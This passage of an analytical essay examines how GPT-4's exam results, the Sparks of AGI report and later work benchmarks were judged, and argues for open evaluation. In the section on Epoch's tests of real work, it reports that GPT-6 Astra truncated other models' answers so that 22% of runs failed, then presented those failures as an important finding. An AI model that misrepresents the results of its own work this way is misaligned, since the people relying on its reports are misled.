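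Narayanan and Kapoor called this method "superficial and sloppy", and argued that it would miss a question whose names and numbers someone had changed. That is only partly right. Suppose a website carries a copy of a 300-character question in which one six-letter name, somewhere in the middle, is different. A 50-character string can start at 251 places in the question, and 55 of those strings include at least one letter of the name. Each random string therefore has about a 22% chance of touching the change. The copy escapes only if all three strings do:

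(55 / 251)³ ≈ 0.01.

The program would catch this copy about 99% of the time. If the copy had three such changes, well spread out, the program would miss it about 28% of the time. If the changes were less than 50 characters apart throughout, the program would always miss it, because every 50-character string would include a change. Fifty characters is about ten words, so the method would miss a word problem with new names and numbers throughout, and almost any paraphrase.

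Narayanan and Kapoor suggested comparing embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists even if they share few words. But they admitted that there is no objective way to decide how similar is too similar.

OpenAI's method could also raise false alarms. For the AP exams, OpenAI used free-response questions from 2022, after the training data cutoff. Its program still flagged all three English Literature questions, probably because it matched standard instructions or well-known passages quoted in the questions.

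OpenAI warned that small differences in wording could hide a copied question. It also compared GPT-4's accuracy on flagged and unflagged questions. The table shows multiple-choice results for some of the exams with many flagged questions.

| Exam | Questions flagged | Correct on flagged questions | Correct on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP English Literature | 82% | 76% | 60% |
| AP US History | 64% | 94% | 100% |
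| LSAT | 39% | 64% | 84% |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 71% | 88% |
| GRE Verbal | 25% | 100% | 97% |

If GPT-4 had owed its scores to memorized questions, it should have done better on the flagged ones. It did on some exams, but on others, including the LSAT, it did much worse. This is good evidence that word-for-word copies did not inflate the scores much. It is weaker evidence about reworded copies, because the program would not have flagged those. The program also did not check for answers, so some flagged questions may have appeared in the training data without them. Such questions would help a model far less than a Codeforces problem with its solution posted underneath.

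Contamination happened elsewhere. OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and left BIG-bench out of its results. It had deliberately trained GPT-4 on some of the practice problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and advised readers to allow for this when interpreting the model's score of 92%. OpenAI was probably not trying to cheat, since it disclosed both facts, but the accident shows how easily test questions get into a very large collection of text.

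### What an exam can show about a person

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures, in the kind of subject they are testing. The bar exam, which American lawyers take before they can practice, has some validity for people because of an argument that examiners rarely need to spell out:

1. Nobody can memorize the answers to every question that might come up.
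2. So a candidate who answers new questions correctly knows the rules and can apply them.
3. Someone who can apply the rules in an exam can usually learn to apply them for clients.

The first premise is doubtful for GPT-4, which had seen far more questions of the same kind than any candidate had. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought the bar exam tests too much knowledge and too little practical skill, so it overemphasizes "precisely the thing that language models are good at". If a court issues a surprising ruling or a new technology raises a new legal problem, a model has little earlier text to draw on.

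Exams leave out many abilities that human candidates share, so a good score gives no reason to think that a machine has them. For example, examiners don't test whether a candidate can remember yesterday's conversation with a client, because nearly everyone can, but GPT-4 kept no memory between sessions.

Narayanan and Kapoor credited Bender with the general point. On Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, she acknowledged that the bar exam at least tries to measure whether people can gather the knowledge they need to practice law, but said nobody had shown that it corresponds to anything valuable or interesting in a language model.

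A reader asked whether this argument would make standardized tests "completely bogus" for people too, since some doctors do brilliantly in exams and badly with patients. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the comments on their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, that the problem does affect people but is greater for language models, because models memorize orders of magnitude more. Their answer is sensible but milder than their essay's subtitle, in which they called human benchmarks "meaningless for bots". If the difference is one of degree, a model's score still means something, and comparing it with the model's results at work would show how much.

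*Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper about language models in legal practice, takes a more moderate view. It calls GPT-4's result "unquestionably impressive", because parts of the exam require candidates to draft memos about complicated situations, but concludes that passing once reveals little about how the model would handle real legal problems. That seems right, and it means the objection about construct validity shows only that the exam was poor evidence of GPT-4's legal ability, not that GPT-4 was bad at legal work.

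### The "top 10%" on the bar exam

Even someone who accepts the bar exam as a measure of legal ability has reason to doubt OpenAI's best-known figure, GPT-4's score at the 90th percentile. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2023), Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT, found that OpenAI had given sources for its other percentiles but not for this one. The organization that writes the Uniform Bar Exam does not publish percentiles. The most likely source was an unofficial conversion from the Illinois bar exam, whose February 2019 chart put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

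February is a misleading month for comparison because most people who take the exam then have already failed it in July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-time takers. Martínez therefore looked at a July chart and then estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-time takers.

The exam is worth 400 points, half for multiple-choice questions and half for written work. GPT-4 scored 158 and 140, or 298 in total. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The examiners adjust the written scores to have about the same average, so Martínez took 287.6 as the average total. He then assumed that scores follow a bell curve and estimated their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread, from the pass mark and pass rate in New York:

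σ = (x − μ) / z,

where x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is the point on a standard bell curve that has the same share of people below it as failed the exam. With μ and σ, he could work out what share of candidates scored below GPT-4. For people who passed, he repeated the calculation after removing every score below 270, the most common pass mark.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
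|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows depend on Martínez's assumptions, and his abstract gives the 48th percentile among people who passed, not the 45th. But the July figures come from a published chart, and they already put GPT-4 far below the top 10%.

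The written score may also be too high. The researchers who ran the exam for OpenAI, from the legal software company Casetext and Stanford's CodeX center, did not report using an official marking guide. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from Maryland, which had no published scores. The graders were lawyers but did not report any training in marking bar exams, and at first they knew which answers were GPT-4's. The researchers later had independent lawyers mark some answers blind, and those lawyers gave the same scores or higher ones. Martínez calculated that if the true written score was nine points lower, GPT-4's written work would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-time candidates.

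Martínez ran the multiple-choice half of the exam 50 times and got an average of 75.6%, compared with 75.7% in the original. GPT-4 got 70.9% when he simply asked it to answer the question, and 79.5% when he gave it detailed instructions and worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. GPT-4's percentile therefore depends partly on how well someone wrote the prompt, which a single figure doesn't show.

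Narayanan and Kapoor had inferred that the bar exam was new and therefore less open to contamination. But according to Martínez, the multiple-choice questions were official ones that the examiners' organization had already put on sale. OpenAI's program found no copies of them in the training data, but *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* points out that outsiders cannot verify this.

People taking the bar exam also have little reason to aim for a high score, because they only have to pass. Alexander (2024) reports in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that Martínez explained this to New York lawyers by comparing the exam to a military fitness test. Someone who must run a mile in seven minutes to pass may not train to run it faster, even if they could. Candidates' scores may therefore understate their ability, which would make GPT-4's rank look better than it should.

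Still, GPT-4 almost certainly passed the bar exam, since it scored 28 points above the usual pass mark. Martínez put GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile among first-time candidates, so GPT-4 improved on it by about 60 percentile points. OpenAI was right to report a big jump between the two models but wrong about how GPT-4 ranked among people.

### The method of the Sparks report

It is harder to say what the Sparks report measured, because "general intelligence" is much vaguer than legal ability. Marcus objected that the claim about an early, incomplete AGI was "entirely open to interpretation", and asked whether it would also cover a calculator, Siri or the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. If the claim fits almost any machine, no experiment can test it. This is a fair objection to the headline claim, but the paper's statement that GPT-4 performed close to human level on particular tasks is specific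 enough to test.

An impressive answer shows that GPT-4 could produce it at least once, but not how often it would. A model that succeeds at a task one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Comparing GPT-4 with people would have required choosing the tasks in advance, counting the failures and giving people the same tasks.

The Microsoft researchers acknowledged in their introduction, as Sap pointed out to Metz, that their approach was subjective and informal and might not meet the rigorous standards of scientific evaluation. Sap based his complaint about "PR pitches" on this admission. Bubeck and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, told Metz that they had been unsure how to describe GPT-4's behavior and settled on "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination, which partly supports Sap's complaint. The team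 was honest about its informal method, but such a method could not support the conclusion in the paper's title.

Bender and her co-host Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, applied the objection about construct validity to the whole paper. Bender, who said she had only skimmed it, complained that the Microsoft team used one test after another as evidence of intelligence without explaining why any of them would be a good test of it in a language model. She and Hanna repeated the criticism in their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024), where they called the paper "junk science".

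They also objected to the source of the team's definition of intelligence, a 1994 Wall Street Journal editorial signed by 52 psychologists during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ and its role in American society. The signatories defended IQ research and denied that IQ tests were biased against Black Americans. Bender answered that the tests largely measure how comfortable people are with the way white middle-class families talk.

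The editorial's claims about race are a good reason not to cite it casually, but they do not make its definition of intelligence wrong. The more direct problem for Microsoft is that GPT-4 did not fully meet that definition. The word "general" is also a problem. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so psychologists can learn a lot from a few tests. GPT-4 scored near the top on GRE Verbal and near the bottom on Codeforces, so its success on one set of tasks is a poor guide to how it will do on another.

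The best defense of the informal method is that the standard tests had the faults the skeptics described, as Bubeck himself had said, so it was reasonable to invent odd tasks such as stacking eggs under a laptop. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought in 2023 that the field needed qualitative studies more than quantitative ones, because nobody yet knew which numbers to collect. The problem with the Sparks report was therefore its large conclusion more than its informal method.

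Inventing tasks doesn't fully remove the worry about memorization either. The Microsoft team asked GPT-4 to program an optimizer, the part of the training software that adjusts a network's parameters, and stated that this optimizer did not exist in the literature or online. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers objected that the team had not said how it knew this.

Another reader defended GPT-4, reporting that it passed Mitchell's reworded exam question every time. Someone replied that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 on the rewordings. Outsiders could not rule that out, but no result can count in a model's favor if critics using the contamination argument treat a failure as proof that it cannot reason and a success as proof only that it has seen the question before. New questions can settle the dispute, as fresh olympiad problems later did for reasoning models.

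A reader of Marcus's essay agreed with him about secrecy but disputed his objection about definitions. The reader argued that AGI had never meant perfect accuracy, since ordinary people are unreliable too, and that GPT-4 fell within the human range on most subjects. That is a reasonable definition of AGI, but Microsoft used a different one, which somewhat supports Marcus's complaint that the term could mean almost anything.

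### Tests of real work

Narayanan and Kapoor proposed measuring real work instead of exam performance. They wrote that letting people use the internet while competing with a model would be a somewhat better test, but still the wrong one. They mainly wanted studies of professionals using AI in their jobs, because they thought it far-fetched that ChatGPT could replace those professionals. They also warned that statistics about work can mislead. Microsoft had reported that 40% of the code submitted by users of its programming assistant was AI-generated and unmodified, but if most of that was routine code that programmers would otherwise have copied and pasted, the assistant had saved them very little time.

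By 2026 several groups were testing models on work tasks, mostly to see whether a model could do the work alone. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (July 2026) reported on a University of California, Berkeley study in which popular models scored below 25% on tasks from more than 50 industries.

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The researchers judged each result against the requirements they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In October the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

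Hong and her co-authors warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision every time if a person had handed it in. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It limited the length of their answers so severely that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Scores were higher on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that called for judgment.

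The test has a built-in bias towards failure, however. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and that step is now partly automated. If researchers remove each task a model masters, models will always seem to fail at everything left.

Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about exams, since two models with almost the same test results differed widely at work. But the comparison covers only one pair of models and one employer, so it does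 not show that benchmarks are useless for comparing GPT-4 with models released years later.

Tests of real work have to be valid too, and their results depend on whose work researchers choose. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first that same month. Their test has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. They picked the fields where they expect the best models to matter most and left out fields such as government and real estate. They criticize rival tests for choosing fields by share of the economy. Neither choice is wrong, but someone who wants to know whether a model can help a lawyer should look at the legal tasks rather than the overall ranking.

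Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis since 2023. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They think people and organizations will adapt more slowly than the technology advances, and that the pace of adaptation will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They are also impatient with some resistance to AI, and cite bans on AI legal advice as an example of protecting the status quo for its own sake.

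They have broadened their doubts about exams into a claim that there is "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Epoch's results show a gap but don't clearly show that it is growing. Fable's average rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November rounds, if the two are comparable. Kapoor and colleagues have begun their own series of tests on long, messy tasks. In the first results, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

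## The demand for open evaluation

Arguments about GPT-4's exam results and demonstrations continued partly because outsiders could not search its training data or rerun Microsoft's tests on the same model. Several critics therefore asked for open evaluation, a demand that someone deeply impressed by GPT-4 could also make. Open evaluation would give outsiders enough information about a model's version, training data and test conditions to check and repeat the results.

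### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI said that GPT-4 was a transformer trained on publicly available and licensed data, then tuned with human feedback. Its technical report gave "no further details" about the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used, the construction of the dataset or the training method. OpenAI also did not release the model's parameters, and each of these omissions ruled out some kind of test.

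| Withheld | What outsiders could not test |
|---|---|
| Training data | Whether GPT-4 had already seen a question, or one very like it |
| Size and computing power | Whether GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 because it was bigger or because OpenAI had found a better method |
| Architecture | Whether OpenAI had changed the standard design that Marcus and LeCun thought too limited |
| Training method | Which abilities came from next-token prediction and which from later, targeted training |
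| Parameters | What the network represents internally, and whether two tests used the same model |

Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on extra examples of accurate question-answering and on simulated conversations that GPT-4 itself had written. Its better scores on factual tests may therefore come partly from practice on that kind of question, but outsiders couldn't tell how much.

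Secrecy also weakened a result that OpenAI was proud of. It reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The formula was

L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where C is computing power and OpenAI fitted a, b and c to the smaller models. But it measured the loss on its own private code and plotted computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so nobody else could repeat the prediction.

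Other developers had published far more about their models than OpenAI had about GPT-4. *AI System Disclosures*, by the US government agency NTIA, contrasts GPT-4 with BLOOMZ, a language model by the BigScience research project, which was released with a description of its specific data sources and a paper on its tuning.

OpenAI gave two reasons for its silence, competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more dangerous. He considered training data a technology to be protected, like the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

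### What the critics asked for

Marcus said the single most critical question was whether GPT-4 could generalize to new cases. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which cases were new without seeing the training data. Marcus also passed on a warning from his co-author Ernest Davis that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to that data. If a critic publishes a puzzle that one version fails and the next version solves, the model may have improved in general or may only have learned that puzzle. LeCun raised the second possibility about a problem he had posted on Twitter, which he thought people might have typed into ChatGPT and so passed on to GPT-4.

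The evidence supports part of this charge. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Kahn that feedback from ChatGPT users had helped refine GPT-4. OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations for possible use in training unless the user opted out, according to *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (Rogers, 2023). From 1 March 2023, OpenAI by default did not train on text sent through its API, the interface that programmers use. A careful researcher could therefore keep a new test out of the training data, but only if everyone else who used the questions was equally careful. None of this shows that any particular researcher's questions were used in training.

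Melanie Mitchell made the broadest demand. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, written around the start of April 2023, she explained why she had not signed the open letter calling for a pause. The letter stated that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and cited the Sparks report as evidence. Mitchell did not accept that citation, because outsiders had neither the version of GPT-4 that Microsoft tested nor the data behind it. She called for independent evaluation in place of "just trust us" results from companies that profit from the technology. She also wanted government support for research on AI's abilities and limits, with results open to anyone.

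In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors answered the same letter on 31 March. They asked for regulation that would make companies "document and disclose the training data and model architectures", mainly so that the public could hold builders responsible for what their products do. A company could meet this demand with good documentation without letting anyone rerun its tests, whereas Mitchell's demand also requires access.

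Researchers in computational linguistics who propose a new method normally compare it with a well-known system, the baseline, and reviewers had begun to ask for comparisons with ChatGPT and GPT-4. Anna Rogers, a computational linguist, proposed a rule that reviewers may require comparisons only with models that are "open and reasonably reproducible". She defined an open model as one that people can download, run offline and pass on, and whose makers document the training data for each version.

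She argues that comparing a method with GPT-4 teaches researchers almost nothing. If their method does better, they cannot rule out that GPT-4 does something similar internally. If it does worse, the cause might be GPT-4's size, its training data, or the inclusion of the test in that data. Reporting faults also has a drawback, because a researcher who documents a prejudiced answer gives the company a free example to fix, while the training data that produced the prejudice probably stays the same.

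The rule is sensible, but Rogers's further claim that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied" is too strong. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, sorted conclusions by how open a model must be to support them. A closed model can show that a task is possible, or propose solutions that people can check, such as mathematical proofs. Measuring a closed model's performance is sound only in principle, because the developer may change the model. Explaining a model's behavior from its internal workings requires the parameters, and sometimes the training data too.

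Michaelov and colleagues add a difficulty that Rogers mentioned only briefly. Companies often build chatbots by adding other components to a language model, which may include hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If such a chatbot multiplies correctly, the answer may have come from the calculator. This matters for nearly every claim about what next-token prediction can produce.

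Knowing the training data would not have settled every question either. Rogers argued that ChatGPT's ability to play chess, badly, would hardly be newsworthy if we knew that it had been trained on a lot of chess. But researchers knew exactly which games Othello-GPT had trained on, and they still had to look inside the network to find out whether it tracked the board.

### Models that changed or disappeared

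Even researchers who only wanted to measure GPT-4's performance had trouble, because the model kept changing. Microsoft's early version was never public. OpenAI offered dated snapshots of later versions through its API but kept each available for only a few months. By April 2023, it had begun to retire Codex, a popular programming model.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, measured the changes by giving the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots. The result that drew the most attention was a fall in GPT-4's accuracy on questions about prime numbers, from 97.6% to 2.4% in the first version of the paper, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become stupid.

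Within days, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They argued that the model's behavior had changed but its capability had not. Companies rarely repeat the expensive first stage of training, which gives a model its abilities, but they often repeat the cheaper tuning, which affects when the model uses them.

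Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's score still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, but the March score could have come from checking only the last digit. About 67% of the composite numbers in their range, 1,000 to 20,000, end in an even digit or a 5, so a program that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84%. This shortcut would not have helped on Narayanan and Kapoor's test, which left out composites with any factor below 30. The March version's written answers are consistent with its using the shortcut. It correctly rejected 16,450 as even and 9,175 as divisible by 5, but wrongly said that 4,323 is not divisible by 3.

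A second task is better evidence because a model is unlikely to score well on it by guessing. A number is "happy" if you reach 1 by repeatedly adding the squares of its digits. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. Chen and colleagues asked how many happy numbers there are in a short range. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and its average answer shrank from more than 2,000 characters to 10. The June version had stopped writing out its steps, although the prompt asked for them. Without that request, the two versions scored about 27% and 32%.

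Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the results did not show a loss of ability. The June version might have done just as well with a prompt that got it to write out its steps. But their explanation relied on how companies usually train models, and outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had trained this one that way. Some results also improved, with GPT-3.5 doing better on the prime number questions and GPT-4 on questions that require combining several facts.

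The distinction was little comfort to people who relied on the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged. A prompt that worked in March could fail in June without warning. The programmer Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse but thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here". In July 2023, OpenAI said that most measures had improved but conceded that performance on some tasks might get worse.

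The problem continued after GPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed by the second test.

It is harder to say how much closed models damage research. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 papers from two leading conferences. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, only 18 seemed to come with complete code and data. The team got five of those to run and could not fully reproduce any, though two seemed partly reproducible. The other 13 failed because their original researchers' materials were incomplete, which an open model would not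 have fixed.

### The case for secrecy

The critics accepted the commercial argument for secrecy up to a point. Marcus wrote that he did not expect Coca-Cola to publish its formula, and Rogers agreed that companies may choose to be wholly commercial. They objected to a company that kept its methods secret and still wanted scientific credit. The objection seems fair, because OpenAI presented GPT-4's scores in a technical report full of graphs and tables, which a reader would reasonably take as evidence.

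On safety, Sutskever argued that models would eventually make it easy to cause great harm, so developers should not reveal how to build them. This is a good reason to keep parameters private, since nobody can take them back once they are public, and perhaps training methods too. It is a much weaker reason to stop an auditor from searching the training data for exam questions. Sutskever saw "merit" in the idea that outside study helps people develop safeguards, and said OpenAI gave some research institutions access for that purpose. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI's reasons were good but that companies should not make such decisions alone.

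A more practical defense is that outsiders learned a great deal without special access. OpenAI released Evals, a free program for testing its models, so that anyone could report the models' shortcomings. Ordinary users and researchers discovered that GPT-4 had trouble with base-9 addition, renamed blocks and recent programming problems. They needed only a way to send it questions and, for the programming problems, the training cutoff date that OpenAI had disclosed.

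This kind of access is much better at revealing failures than at confirming successes. If GPT-4 cannot add in base 9, that is a limitation of the model regardless of its training data, but a correct answer could always have been in that data. Secrecy about the training data therefore hurt GPT-4's defenders at least as much as its critics.

### What companies and governments did next

In October 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, including Bommasani and Kapoor, published the first Foundation Model Transparency Index. It scored ten developers on 100 questions about what they disclosed. The average was 37, and OpenAI got 48 for GPT-4. The average rose to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers invited companies to submit information, but fell to about 40 in December 2025. The questions were tougher that year, so the drop may overstate the decline in disclosure. Still, companies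 remained most secretive about subjects the critics had raised in 2023, including training data and computing power.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, made more difference. In 2023, Sutskever predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that releasing models openly was unwise. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). That August, OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models.

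Open-weight models solve the problem of changing versions, because a downloaded copy stays the same. They also let researchers examine the parameters. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, found more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required access to the parameters. But most developers of these models do not release the training data, so Marcus's question about which cases are new often remains unanswered. A few do, including the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data for its OLMo models and so meets nearly all of Rogers's conditions.

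The strongest models are usually still closed. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up". *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* (Eastwood) reports that open models reach about 90% of closed models' performance at release, yet closed models account for about 80% of use. Researchers can now study a model much better than GPT-4 in full detail, but usually not the model whose capabilities are in dispute.

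ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main conferences in Rogers's field, now meets part of her demand by advising reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines. Michaelov and colleagues know of no other such policy and cite surveys in which the use of closed models in research is common and often growing.

Researchers also tried to get around secret training data by keeping their tests secret, which works only if the developer cannot see them. In late 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, and OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of them. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and admitted that it should have been more open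 about the arrangement. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That was not the model OpenAI had tested in December, and the test conditions differed, so the gap does not prove cheating. Outsiders had much the same problem with the early GPT-4 that Microsoft tested, which also differed from the public model.

Governments took up the demand for documentation. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) names the European Union's AI Act and California's Assembly Bill 2013 as laws that require disclosure. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models already on the market, such as GPT-4, got two more years to comply. These rules partly meet the demand made in the stochastic parrots paper. But the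 public summary covers only broad types of data and the main websites, so it can't show whether a particular exam question was in the training data. The documentation that describes a model's architecture goes to regulators rather than the public. OpenAI has still not published what data it used to train GPT-4.

In March 2023, OpenAI wrote that it was committed to independent auditing. The closest thing to what Melanie Mitchell wanted came in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently on agreed subjects, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

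These evaluators can see things that no outside critic of GPT-4 could. But the companies choose who gets access, and other researchers cannot repeat the evaluators' work without it. Mitchell had asked for research whose results are open to anyone, but so far the public cannot check the findings and has to trust the evaluators as well as the companies.

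## Dated predictions about GPT-4 and how they turned out

Forecasts made before GPT-4's release leave critics and admirers less room to reinterpret its results. On Christmas Day 2022, eleven weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, Marcus published seven "dark predictions" about it, though he guaranteed that "minds will be blown".

Scoring a forecast fairly requires knowing its wording, its date and roughly what result would have shown it to be wrong. The results of GPT-4 and similar models up to 2025 count most. Results from their successors in late 2026 need a separate score because six of the seven predictions were about GPT-4 in particular.

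| Prediction | Clear test? | GPT-4-class systems, 2024–2025 | Successors, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foolish errors that are hard to predict | No, Marcus gave no rate | Right | Errors rarer, still hard to predict |
| 2. Unreliable reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world | Partly | Right | Largely out of date for mathematics, less so for space and images |
| 3. Common hallucinations | No, Marcus gave no rate | Right | Depends heavily on the model |
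| 4. Output that other programs cannot reliably use | Partly | Right at first, then less so | Wrong about connecting them, partly right about reliability |
| 5. No general intelligence | Yes, for some examples | Right | No model reliably does arbitrary tasks |
| 6. Alignment unsolved | No | Right | Still unsolved |
| 7. Scaling alone not enough | Not before AGI arrives | Pending | Pending |

Marcus gave no numbers, which made his predictions easier to fulfill. "A significant number" of stupid errors could mean one answer in five or one in five hundred.

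### Foolish errors

Marcus predicted that GPT-4 would be a "bull in a china shop" that would often do what people wanted and sometimes not, and that it would be hard to tell which in advance. This described GPT-4 well, since it could pass the bar exam but could also say that 4,323 is not divisible by 3. When GPT-4 came out, Marcus said that OpenAI's secrecy about the training data also made failures hard to predict.

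*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains the best test of this prediction on newer models. The test distinguishes what a model can do from what it does every time. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three versions with different names, wording or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

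The strictest score is the probability that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. If cⱼ is the number of correct answers out of six on question j, the score for one family is

C(c₁, 4)/15 × C(c₂, 4)/15 × C(c₃, 4)/15 × C(c₄, 4)/15,

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct answers, and 15 is the number of ways to choose four of all six. A single mistake is expensive. A model with five correct answers on one question and six on each of the others scores only 5/15, or one third.

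The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% and 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the strict score.

The pattern of errors matters more for Marcus's prediction than their number. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6% of the time. If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, it would get 16 in a row about 49% of the time (0.956¹⁶). It actually did so 80.5% of the time, so its mistakes must cluster on particular questions that it repeatedly gets wrong. Yet Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. When one of the top 12 models got a question wrong, it usually got the other three in the family right all six times. Checking a model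 on one question therefore tells you little about how it will do on a nearly identical one, which is very close to what Marcus meant by errors that are "hard to fully predict".

Other models' failures are a better guide to which questions a model will fail. In one family of questions about space, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. This suggests that the errors have causes researchers could find, even if users can't predict them.

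These scores do not measure how often models make mistakes in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong in mid-2026. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on a single try. No volunteer answered the same question more than once, so there is no human score for consistency.

### Reasoning about the world

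Marcus's second prediction was that GPT-4 would solve many individual items from earlier tests but still make mistakes, especially in longer and more complex scenarios. GPT-4's trouble with base-9 sums, renamed blocks and four-digit multiplication supports this. The mathematical part was badly out of date by late 2026, because AI systems had by then proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades.

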